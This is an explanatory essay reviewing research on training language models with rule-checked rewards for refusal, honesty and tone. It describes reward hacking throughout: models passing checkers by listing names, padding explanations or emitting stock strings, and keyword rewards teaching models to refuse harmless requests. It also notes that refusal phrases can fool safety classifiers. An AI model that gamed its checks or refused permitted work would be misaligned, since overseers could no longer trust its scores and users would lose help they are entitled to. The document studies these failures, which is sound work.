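# Can rule-checked rewards safely train refusal, honesty and tone?

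## What a rule-checked reward measures and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving each of its outputs a numerical score and making high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers apply it to language models late in training, after a model has learned to predict text and to imitate examples of good answers. The score is called the reward, the model being trained is called the policy, and the model as it was before reinforcement learning is called the base model.

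In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, the reward comes from a second neural network trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of open language models, introduced a variant called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program replaces that network. A response earned 10 points if the program found it correct and nothing otherwise. The roughly 30,000 training prompts were mathematics problems with known answers and instructions whose constraints a program could test. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, credits RLVR with much of the recent progress in reasoning, but adds that it is limited to tasks with clean, checkable outcomes.

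Developers have since applied the idea to behaviors without such outcomes, including when to refuse a request, how honest to be and what tone to take. In this wider sense, a rule-checked reward is any training score based on stated rules. Either a program (a checker) or a language model (a grader) applies the rules.

### From a score to a changed model

Verma (2026) describes the training loop in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training. The trainer draws a batch of prompts, and the policy writes several complete responses to each. The reward function scores each response. An algorithm then converts each score into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the response did than a baseline. The update raises the probability of the tokens (word fragments) in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest, and a cap limits how much the policy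 can change in one step. The updated policy then responds to the next batch of prompts.

The main choice is the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the common algorithm today, which uses the average score of a group of attempts at the same prompt as its baseline. Earlier methods needed a second large network to estimate the baseline.

Suppose the policy answers one question four times and the checker scores the answers 1, 1, 0, 0. The average is 0.5. Subtracting it from each score gives an advantage of +0.5 for each accepted answer and −0.5 for each rejected one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) recommend this version, which they call Dr. GRPO, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. The original GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.5 here, so its advantages are +1 and −1.

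Suppose the second accepted answer is wrong. Its tokens receive the same +0.5 as those of the right answer, so the update reinforces both equally. Had the checker caught the mistake, the scores would have been 1, 0, 0, 0 and the advantages +0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for each of the others. The false positive (an accepted response that fails the criterion) therefore makes the update reinforce the wrong answer instead of discouraging it, and reinforce the right answer less. As Bay and Yearick (2026) write in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, "GRPO does not decide truth by itself"; it receives only the scores, so it cannot correct the checker's mistake.

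If all four answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick prove that, for right-or-wrong scores under the original GRPO, the size of the update is proportional to the group's standard deviation, √(k(G−k))/G for k accepted answers out of G. If a policy passes a prompt 5% of the time, all the answers in a group of eight will get the same score about two times in three. So if the base model refuses a certain kind of request on every sample, a reward for answering it has nothing to reinforce.

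### The penalty for drifting

Trainers usually subtract a second term from the reward. The full objective is to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, π is the policy, π_ref is a fixed reference model (usually the base model), and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The coefficient β sets the price of drift. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the term: a policy that maximizes a learned reward alone may exploit that reward's errors.

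Liu and colleagues dropped the penalty. A learned reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, so the policy has to stay close to them. They argue that a rule-based checker removes this concern. This argument is good when the rule and the goal coincide, as they nearly do when a program compares a final number with an answer key. It is much weaker when a keyword pattern stands in for politeness, because as the policy moves to new kinds of text, matching the same pattern may no longer indicate politeness.

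Keeping the penalty does not solve the problem either. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from a known result about the policy that exactly maximizes the penalized objective. That policy's probability for each response is proportional to the base model's probability times e^(r/β). Accepted responses all have the same r, so they get the same multiplier. If the base model wrote three correct accepted answers for every wrong accepted one, the ideal trained policy passes the checker more often but keeps that ratio, whatever the value of β. Real training takes small steps on a network that shares its parameters across all prompts, and there the ratio can shift in either direction.

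### Three families of reward

A user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner. It generally isn't, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding. Three kinds of reward could score the model's reply.

Pattern matching searches for fixed strings or formats. A checker that gives one point for the word "doctor" would give that point to a reply of only "Ask your doctor" and to a false reassurance ending with the same three words. Rewards that detect refusals by stock phrases use pattern matching, as do the constraint checks in *Tulu 3*.

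A similarity reward compares the reply with a reference text. Suppose the reference is "No, the combination raises the risk of bleeding", and the score is the share of its eight words that reappear in the reply. The wrong answer "Yes, the combination lowers the risk of bleeding" scores six out of eight, while the correct answer "Avoid it: together they can cause dangerous bleeding" scores one. BLEU and ROUGE, devised for judging translations and summaries, are less crude because they count overlapping word sequences, but they have the same weakness. Wolfe notes that they tend to agree poorly with human preferences on open-ended tasks, where a good answer may look nothing like the reference. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) recounts how earlier models trained with word overlap as the reward produced non-fluent text with high scores, and how measures of similarity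 in meaning later reduced the problem.

The third family uses a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader applies to the reply. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe the usual reward as a weighted sum of the results. A rubric for the ibuprofen question might give 5 points for naming the bleeding risk, 3 for advising the user to consult a doctor or pharmacist, and 2 for plain language. A reply that meets only the first and last criteria scores 7 out of 10. A competent grader can tell "raises" from "lowers", so it is much better than word counting. But the grader is still a model that makes errors, and anything the rubric omits adds nothing to the score. If no criterion covers asking whether the user has already taken both drugs, the policy gets no reward for asking.

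### Three ways to lack a right answer

Writers on this subject often call everything outside mathematics and code "non-verifiable", which obscures differences that affect what a better reward could achieve.

Much of honesty concerns facts that a checker can't verify from the reply alone. The text may not show whether the model opened a document it cites, or whether an obscure date is right. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes this point about chains of reasoning, where a fabricated but plausible step looks the same as a valid one if there is no ground-truth reference. A log of the model's actions, a database or an expert with time to check can expose errors that the text doesn't reveal.

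When a model should refuse depends on the policy chosen by whoever runs the system. A chemistry tutor for university students and a homework helper for children may both be right to give opposite replies to the same question about explosives. Gehrmann observes that judgments about correct refusal depend on the application and its policies, and Wolfe points out that developers often revise their safety specifications as new needs and failures appear. Once an operator has written a policy down, a grader's accuracy means only that it applies that policy correctly, so even a perfectly accurate grader will enforce the policy's mistakes.

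Tone is a matter of judgment. Verma groups it with style and chat helpfulness as qualities that developers can't check with a program and must judge by taste. Even if most of a hundred readers agree on which of two replies sounds warmer, the rest have made no error that better evidence would expose. The best available target is a distribution of opinions from a chosen group of people.

A single reply can raise all of these problems. When a model declines a request, the decision to decline is a matter of policy, the reason it gives may be false, and some users may feel lectured.

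### Reward hacking

A reward that stands in for some other quality is a proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal account of how a proxy can mislead. Write J_proxy(π) for a policy's average proxy score and J_true(π) for its average on the quality its designers want. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

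J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) while J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

One example is a cleaning robot in a house where the attic, bedroom and kitchen matter equally. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although their true values are 1 and 2. If it is rewarded for both the attic and the bedroom, a less valuable result can never earn more than a more valuable one, even though cleaning the kitchen still earns nothing. Roughly, leaving things out of the reward is harmless as long as together they matter no more than each thing it includes.

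That condition is hard to meet. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when all policies are considered, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant. They concede that the definition is conservative. A proxy counts as hackable if a bad pair of policies exists anywhere, even if training would never move from one to the other.

In practice, researchers use "reward hacking" to mean that the proxy score rises during training while the intended quality stalls or falls. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a run as hacking only when true reward drops below that of the base policy. A run that gains ten points of real quality and then loses four would not count as hacking under this definition. The broader definition is more useful for deciding when to stop training because it identifies the problem earlier.

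Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the penalty). As d grows, the gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. In their setup, a KL penalty helped about as much as stopping early, though they warn that this finding may depend on the training settings. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add that the safe amount of drift grows only with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons behind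 the proxy, so doubling the safe drift requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

Those results concern learned reward models. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives the corresponding condition for rewards from a fixed checker. Let p be the share of responses that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong, so that correct responses make up p(1 − q) of the total. Correctness falls as reward rises whenever the loss from a growing q outweighs the gain from a growing p. For example, if training raises p from 0.60 to 0.80 and q from 0.10 to 0.40, reward rises by 20 points while the share of correct responses falls from 54% to 48%.

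### Four tests of "safely"

The reward can rise whether training succeeds or fails, so showing that a behavior is safe to train this way requires other evidence. Four tests cover most of what can go wrong.

Independent judges, meaning people or models whose scores played no part in training, should confirm the gain. This follows from a theorem by Moya and colleagues, which shows that, for a fixed checker, the complete training record has the same statistical distribution whether the accepted responses are all correct or partly wrong. No analysis of the logs can tell the two cases apart, so someone has to audit the responses themselves. A model judge offers less protection if it shares the grader's blind spots.

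The gain should also survive longer training. A run that stops at or before the peak of the curve that Gao and colleagues found looks like an unqualified success. Skalse and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which true reward rose alongside the proxy for a while and then suddenly collapsed, which is hard to predict from a short run.

Qualities that the reward does not score should not get worse, but *Tulu 3* reports a mild case in which one did. RLVR raised its 8-billion-parameter model from 84.3 to 87.6 on grade-school mathematics and from 81.1 to 82.4 on instruction following, while the model's average over six safety benchmarks fell from 87.2 to 85.5. Some other runs scored even higher on the two trained skills but tended to do worse elsewhere.

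Finally, the trained behavior should appear only on the prompts its designers intended. All prompts share one set of parameters, so an update on one prompt changes the policy's responses to others. Li and colleagues isolated this effect in a tiny model that learned single-digit multiplication from a faulty checker, which always accepted exactly one wrong answer per prompt. Final accuracy averaged 97% when that answer was different for each prompt and 84%, with wide variation between runs, when it was the same for all 64 prompts. When each prompt had its own parameters, accuracy no longer depended on how many prompts shared the wrong answer. A stock apology or reflexive hedge that satisfies a checker on every prompt is more like the shared wrong answer than the varied ones.

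## What happens in mathematics, code and logic when the checker can be fooled

Researchers measure reward hacking exactly by scoring each response twice, once with the flawed checker that supplies the reward and once with an exact test that isn't used in training. This is possible in arithmetic, programming and formal logic, but only partly for honesty and not for tone. The best measurements of how a flawed reward affects a model therefore come from tasks with an answer key.

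### Passing the check without doing the task

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested models on puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, labels each train eastbound or westbound, and asks for a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". An ordinary checker applies the proposed rule to the listed trains and compares the results with the labels, so a response that lists the eastbound trains by name passes without giving a rule. To catch such shortcuts, Helff and colleagues also checked every response against a copy of the puzzle that changed only the names of the trains and cars. A real rule still passes this second check, but a list of names fails.

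Across 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI reasoning model, took the shortcut 368 times and the full GPT-5 only 4 times. GPT-5 mini took it more than 80 times at its high reasoning setting and never at its low one. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models, which Helff and colleagues class as trained without RLVR, never took it. They conclude that the shortcut is specific to RLVR-trained models. The evidence for this is weakened because they only presume which OpenAI models were trained with RLVR, and because two RLVR-trained models from the open Olmo 3 family took no shortcuts either.

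Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the ordinary checker and the other by the renaming test. In the first copy, scores on both tests rose together until about step 250, so stopping at step 200 would have revealed no problem. The ordinary score then kept climbing while the renaming score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a ten-point scale. No gap appeared in the copy trained with the renaming test.

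In that run, real performance stalled. Moya and colleagues made it fall, using a task in which the model rewrites a string of digits according to given rules. Their checker compares only the last two digits, and every prompt includes a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earns the reward. They first trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small open model, on examples of which 30% were correct, 30% were wrong but passed the check, and 40% failed the check. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the model passed the check 99.4% of the time and gave the correct answer 2.2% of the time.

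Moya and colleagues designed this test to go wrong, so the figure shows how bad things can get, not how bad they usually are. Their simpler simulations better show when to worry. When half of the accepted responses were wrong at the start, correctness fell throughout. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 10% it rose along with the reward. In their analysis, accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses, so a growing share adds to the pressure for more errors. Changes that make correct answers more likely may strengthen that pressure by also favoring the accepted errors, or cancel it by working against them.

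### What kind of flaw does the damage

The closest laboratory counterpart to a keyword reward is in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026). They trained small models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker that was sound except that it accepted any response containing a chosen word. Accuracy was 85.6% with a sound checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python", according to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026).

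The two words had different effects because of what the policy wrote along with them. Opening with "Certainly!" left the arithmetic mostly intact, but almost every response soon earned the reward, so the policy had little left to learn from. When the policy used the word "python", it tended to write code it could not run and then make up the output. Egashira and colleagues found that collapse could follow even when the flaw initially affected very few responses. The outcome depended on how often the model already used the word and how much extra reward the word brought. The policy did not adopt a trigger that worked only half the time.

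False negatives did much less harm than false positives. When the checker rejected correct answers written in a certain format, the policy stopped using that format and ended up about as accurate as it was with a sound checker.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of flaws on a task closer to giving honest reasons. Access rules allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the level of authorization. The model must explain each decision by naming the features behind it. Because the features combine in only 124,416 ways, a program can compute exactly which ones determined each decision. The exact reward is high when an explanation names those features and leaves out the rest. Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against this reward and against seven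 degraded versions of it. The model's true score before training was 0.731.

| What the checker rewarded | True score after training | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0.838 and 0.905 | Explanations improved |
| Naming enough features to settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 | Padded its lists |
| Naming the relevant features, with no penalty for extras | 0.692 | Padded its lists |
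| The right decision, whatever the reasons | 0.714 | Learned almost nothing |
| Exact reward with random errors on 5%, 15% or 30% of features | 0.821, 0.678 and 0.641 (first run at each rate) | Learned less as errors rose |
| Exact reward with one access rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 | Close to the exact reward |
| Exact reward with similar features lumped together | 0.844 and 0.806 | Close to the exact reward |
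| Exact reward with a language model identifying the cited features | 0.865 | Close to the exact reward |

Padding is the clearest case of hacking here. In one run, explanations named eight features when only three mattered, and the checker's score on unseen rules reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The checker that rewarded only the right decision gave the model no signal in 137 of 150 steps, because nearly every response already had the right decision and all the scores in a group were equal.

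Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two prepared explanations. The error rate was 50% for the decision-only checker, 21% for the first padding-prone checker and 3% for the one that lumped some features together. Since GRPO compares responses only with others in the same group, a checker that scores everything too low but ranks responses correctly does little harm. For the same amount of misranking, checkers that overrated explanations did about 2.3 times as much damage as checkers that underrated them.

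These results replicated in direction but not in size. On a second implementation, the first padding-prone checker lowered the true score in all ten runs, but by between 0.017 and 0.096 points, compared with 0.218 originally. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it. The good result for the language model also comes from a single run, and its narrow task of identifying which features an explanation names is much easier than judging whether a reply is condescending.

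### Errors that did little harm

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested how unintended gaps in real code test suites affect training. The experiment used MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems with about three tests each. Zhang trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 problems for 400 steps, in five pairs of runs. In each pair, one run was rewarded using the original tests and the other using about a hundred extra tests per problem. Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance, including the rule that a loss of less than 1.5 points would count as acceptable.

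The leaky tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but the models trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower on unseen problems, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 on that gap. Overly strict extra tests do not fully explain the extra reward, because an audit of all 2,821 accepted programs that failed the extra tests classed about 48% as wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%.

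Training rewarded real bugs for 400 steps without making them more common. Untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and the share of reward going to wrong programs did not grow. It also did not grow in runs twice as long on two other model families, though the test for one family could easily have missed a moderate rise. Zhang concludes that the leaky tests selected errors the model was already making and did not teach it to exploit the tests. The wrong programs look like honest attempts, unlike the deliberate test-tampering that can spread into broader misbehavior.

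Random errors can also do little harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP while inverting all the test results in randomly chosen groups of responses. With 20% of groups inverted, the average score stayed within one point of the 89.0 reached by clean training, though the confidence interval allows a loss of up to 2.9 points. At 30%, the score fell by about two points. Training tolerates these errors because inverting a group's results reverses every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one, so at 20% the average update still points the right way, at 60% of its normal strength.

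*Rate or Fate?* (2026) works out the more general theory for random errors. Its key quantity is

J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate).

As Gupta and Joshi summarize the result, the policy learns when J is positive, drifts when it is zero and collapses when it is negative. This rule is only a guide, since they report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, where J is still 0.4. They also report that flipping 10% of individual responses lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping whole groups had little effect. Percentages from different studies are also hard to compare. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, a 15% error rate on each of ten features altered about 80% of the explanations that the checker scored.

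All of these tolerance results assume that the checker's errors do not depend on the response's content. Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors each time a prompt came up, and they acknowledge that this does not model errors a checker makes consistently. A keyword check that counts an apology as a refusal does so every time, and the policy controls whether to apologize.

### Why it matters how many prompts share an error

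Zhang's wrong programs also earned reward every time, yet they did not spread. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because the errors differed from problem to problem. In their multiplication experiment, they varied how many prompts shared an accepted wrong answer while keeping the checker's false-positive rate constant.

A calculation shows why sharing could matter. Suppose the policy passes 60% of its attempts on every prompt, and consider one particular wrong answer. Where the checker accepts it, it scores 1 against an average of 0.6, so its advantage is +0.4. Where the checker rejects it, its advantage is −0.6. Let u be the share of prompts on which the checker accepts this answer. If the policy gives the answer equally often everywhere and every update carries over equally to the other prompts, the net push on it is

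0.4u − 0.6(1 − u) = u − 0.6.

Training therefore makes an answer less likely if the checker accepts it on fewer than 60% of prompts, and more likely if the checker accepts it on more. This threshold rises with the pass rate. But if the checker accepts the answer on every prompt, no prompt makes it less likely, however good the policy becomes. The formula does not include the checker's false-positive rate.

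The threshold Li and colleagues derive is a rough approximation, because their test models do not satisfy its assumptions, but the experimental results moved in the predicted direction. Wrong answers made up 12.8% of the rewarded responses before training. After training with exact gradients, their share averaged 2.5% when every prompt had its own accepted wrong answer and 16.0% when all 64 prompts shared one. With the shared answer, the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, and five ended below 12.8%. The difference was much larger under GRPO with sampled responses, where the share fell by 10 percentage points with separate wrong answers and rose by 66 with a shared one.

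The same difference affects which flaws are worth fixing. Li and colleagues gave a checker both a shared error and scattered ones, then compared two repairs that removed equally many accepted errors. The policy was 98.7% accurate when they removed the shared error, but 90.9% accurate when they removed the scattered ones. At a learning rate three times higher, the gap grew to 38 points. The checker's own score was at least 97% in every case, so the training curves would not have shown which repair had worked.

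Stock phrases are at the dangerous end of this scale. A wrong program for sorting a list rarely passes the tests for reversing a string, but "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" passes a keyword check for refusals on any prompt. Likewise, a reflexive "I may be mistaken" passes a check for humility, and a warm opening line passes a check for tone. If the phrase is rewarded on every training prompt, nothing in training discourages it. Based on the calculation, a possible remedy is to include many prompts on which the phrase is not rewarded, such as harmless questions that the model should answer.

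This is still an extrapolation. The model in these experiments has about 100,000 parameters and answers with two digits. Li and colleagues planted the wrong answers in its earlier training. They present their account of the conflicting studies as a hypothesis and have not tested it on a full-sized language model.

### Harmless errors and meaningless gains

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) examine which wrong scores matter. They analyze a simplified policy with a single prompt, in which training reinforces an output at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. They find that two kinds of error are mostly harmless. The first is a wrong score that is still below the policy's starting average, as long as the output is not the best one available. The second is a wrong score for an output that the policy almost never produces. This second guarantee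 covers only outputs below a certain probability, and that limit shrinks exponentially as training gets longer.

Some checker errors even help training. Suppose a mediocre answer deserves 0.5 and has a probability of 60%, the best answer deserves 1 and has a probability of 5%, and everything else deserves 0. The average reward is 0.35. The mediocre answer then gains at a rate of 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 and the best at about 0.05 × 0.65 = 0.03, so training favors the mediocre answer. If the checker wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, the average drops to 0.05, the mediocre answer becomes less likely, and the best one gains faster than before. Partial credit can therefore hurt training when the model finds partly correct answers much easier to produce than fully correct ones.

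A checker that gives too much reward for a stock phrase, such as an apology, may do no harm for a long time if the base model never produces that phrase. But chat models already apologize and hedge a good deal, so the guarantee offers them little protection.

Rewards that carry no information about correctness can still raise a model's accuracy. In *Spurious Rewards*, an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely vanished on a newer competition.

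Researchers disagree about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the contrast between Qwen and Llama and attributes it to contamination, meaning that test problems had leaked into Qwen's earlier training. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them and a Llama model completed 3.8%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that contamination affected its own experiments and argues that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also told the model to solve a math problem. According to the paper, random rewards can make an ability the model already has easier to use.

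Whichever explanation is right, a gain after training does not prove that the reward's content caused it. The doubt is greater for refusal, honesty and tone, because most chat models can already be cautious, frank or polite when asked. A study that trains tone or refusal with a rule-checked reward should therefore include a run with random rewards and use more than one model family, as Gupta and Joshi recommend for mathematics.

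### What carries over to tasks without an answer key

GRPO uses only the scores to update a policy, so it works the same way for refusal, honesty and tone. A policy trained on refusals will lose its training signal when every response in a group passes, just as the policy explaining access decisions did. Padding should also recur, because a rubric that rewards each relevant point but never penalizes an irrelevant one has the same flaw that the padded explanations exploited in their checkers.

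Audits can also be used for some behaviors. Moya and colleagues prove that no correction based only on the checker's record, including a penalty for drifting from the base model, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without sacrificing correct responses. Their alternative audits a sample of the accepted responses by labeling each as correct or incorrect. At each step, it makes the errors found in the audit less likely, without letting this adjustment change how fast the overall acceptance rate grows. On the digit task, accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

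Such labels could come from an expert or a log of the model's actions for honesty about facts, and from a reviewer applying the operator's written policy for refusals. For tone, readers will disagree about some labels, but the theorem assumes that each response is either correct or not.

An audit that takes less work can find weak spots before training begins. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count correlated at 0.80 with the share of each problem's reward that later went to such programs. Repairing the 18 worst of the 250 test suites would remove about half of the total. A developer could audit a refusal check the same way, by sampling replies from the base model and having people read the ones that pass.

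Tolerance for noise is the least safe result for developers to assume, because it depends on errors being unrelated to the response's content, and a grader's errors often depend on the response's wording. This happens even in mathematics when a language model does the grading. Gupta and Joshi report one experiment in which 94% of a policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:" because the grader accepted them, and another in which half of the runs on one set of problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

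A low error rate before training also does not guarantee a low one later, because the policy's outputs change and the grader may judge the new ones less accurately. The evidence on all of these points is narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and few train a model with more than 32 billion parameters. Qwen is also the family that improved when trained on random rewards.

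## Refusals scored by keywords and by graded statements

Refusal looks like the easiest of these behaviors to check with a program, because language models usually decline requests in a few stock phrases. A developer can list the phrases, search each reply for them, and add or subtract points depending on whether the request was dangerous. In the most detailed published test, models trained on these rewards learned to refuse harmless requests. OpenAI had more success using a language model to answer narrow yes-or-no questions about each reply.

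### What a list of phrases detects

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how well such a list works. They studied 2,390 exchanges between chat models and student teams defending computer systems in a competition. Their patterns included "I can't help", "I'm unable to" and "could be used for". Three of the researchers labeled 200 replies by hand. The patterns agreed with the majority label 80% of the time, but they flagged 50% of the replies as refusals, while the researchers counted 35%.

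The patterns' labels differed from the people's on 40 replies, and the patterns flagged 30 more replies than the people did. The patterns therefore produced 35 false alarms and missed 5 refusals. About a third of the replies they flagged were not refusals. One likely cause is a phrase such as "could be used for", which also appears in ordinary explanations of what a tool does.

A phrase list also ignores the rest of the reply. If a model apologizes, says it can't help and then gives dangerous instructions, the check records a refusal. Trained classifiers have a related weakness. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that adding a refusal phrase to a harmful reply could make safety classifiers label it harmless, and that smaller classifiers were generally easier to mislead. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *REFLECTOR*, considered matching on opening phrases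 too brittle for a safety reward and used a harm classifier and a large language model instead.

Even a perfect detector can only show whether the model refused. To turn this into a reward, a developer also has to decide which requests the model should refuse and how many points to deduct for each kind of mistake.

### When refusing pays

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of setting those points. Each prompt combined an image with a question, and the model had to answer the harmless ones and refuse the risky ones. A large language model, Qwen3.5-397B, had rated each prompt's risk and written a reference reply. Yao and colleagues first trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes, from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, to imitate good replies, and then applied GRPO.

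Their simplest reward, which they call outcome-only, searched each reply for 11 refusal phrases and scored it as follows.

| Prompt | Reply contains a refusal phrase | Reply contains none |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

A reply also lost 0.01 points per word, lost 0.3 if it was very repetitive, and gained 0.1 if it was longer than five words.

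Suppose the policy can't tell whether a prompt is risky or harmless and puts the chance of risk at p. Leaving the small adjustments aside, refusing earns on average

3p − 1.5(1 − p) = 4.5p − 1.5,

and answering earns the same amount with the opposite sign. Refusing therefore pays whenever p is above one third. Of the 649 unambiguous training prompts, 234 were risky, or 36%. A policy that ignored both the image and the question would score higher by refusing everything than by answering everything.

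The length penalty makes refusing even more attractive. An answer 100 words longer than a stock refusal loses one more point, so refusing scores better on average once the chance of risk exceeds 22%, rather than 33%.

A threshold below one half can be reasonable, because an operator may decide that a dangerous answer is worse than a needless refusal. Under these scores, it is twice as bad. A policy that can tell dangerous prompts from harmless ones still scores highest by answering the harmless ones. But refusing an ambiguous prompt always earns 1.5 points more than answering it, even though the reference replies answer these prompts and add a short safety note. Yao and colleagues chose these values to encourage over-refusal. Their results for this reward therefore show the effect of a badly balanced keyword reward, and a more careful one might do better.

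### Better rewards and larger models

The second reward, which Yao and colleagues call answer-aware, gave less weight to refusal phrases and scored answering an ambiguous prompt slightly higher than refusing it. It also gave up to 3 extra points for using the same words as the reference reply. A third reward added points for mentioning things visible in the image.

A larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, checked each reply for hacking, given the risk label and the reference. It counted a reply as hacking if, for example, the reply was generic, refused unnecessarily, or shrank to a short template. These are the shares of replies it classed as hacking on unambiguous prompts.

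| Model size | Refusal phrases only | With words from the reference | With image keywords as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Reward hacking was less common in larger models, perhaps because they are better at telling risky prompts from harmless ones. But after reinforcement learning with the first reward, the judge still rated the 32-billion-parameter model's replies worse than its earlier ones on 54.9% of prompts, and the average score fell by 0.64 on a ten-point scale. The 2-billion-parameter model's average score fell by 0.98 while its training reward kept rising.

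The second reward raised average quality at every size, by 0.01 to 0.48 points, but 26% to 42% of individual replies got worse.

Most of this improvement probably came from the reference words, not the new refusal scores. The new scores alone move the break-even chance of risk only from 33% to 36%. The word comparison matters more because a stock refusal shares few words with a helpful answer. A reply that covers a quarter of the reference's words earns 1.5 points, and a policy that refuses a harmless prompt loses most of them.

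However, the judge is not fully independent of this reward, because it compared each reply with the same reference whose words raised the reward. It also belongs to the same model family as the policies and the model that wrote the references. Yao and colleagues used the judge in place of human raters and acknowledge that its biases may affect their rates.

They also argue that training created new failures. Their evidence is that, in several runs, hacking was more common among replies that the reward scored above the model's earlier ones. This measure doesn't show whether the earlier replies had the same fault. The fall in quality under the first reward is better evidence, because the judge directly compared replies from before and after training.

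### Ambiguous prompts and visual evidence

Adding ambiguous prompts made hacking more common. Under the first reward, the rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1% for the smallest model and from 33.2% to 39.3% for the next smallest. Yao and colleagues attribute the increase to the reward's design, not the difficulty of the prompts, but their own results weaken this explanation. The second reward favors answering ambiguous prompts, yet the smallest model's rate still rose from 25.5% to 30.6%, almost as much as under the first. The ambiguous setting also added such prompts to the test, so part of the increase may reflect harder questions.

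The third reward was meant to check that the policy had used the image. Before training, a language model listed the objects, people and actions visible in each image, about 19 items on average. The policy earned points for mentioning these items and lost points for words that were in neither the list nor the reference.

Mentioning one of the 19 items added about 0.17 points, while the extra word subtracted 0.01. The policy could therefore raise its reward by adding object names to a reply without using them to answer the question. Hacking was 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points more common under this reward than under the second. A gap of 2.2 percentage points is only about seven of the 320 test prompts, so no single comparison is strong evidence, but the difference was in the same direction at all four sizes.

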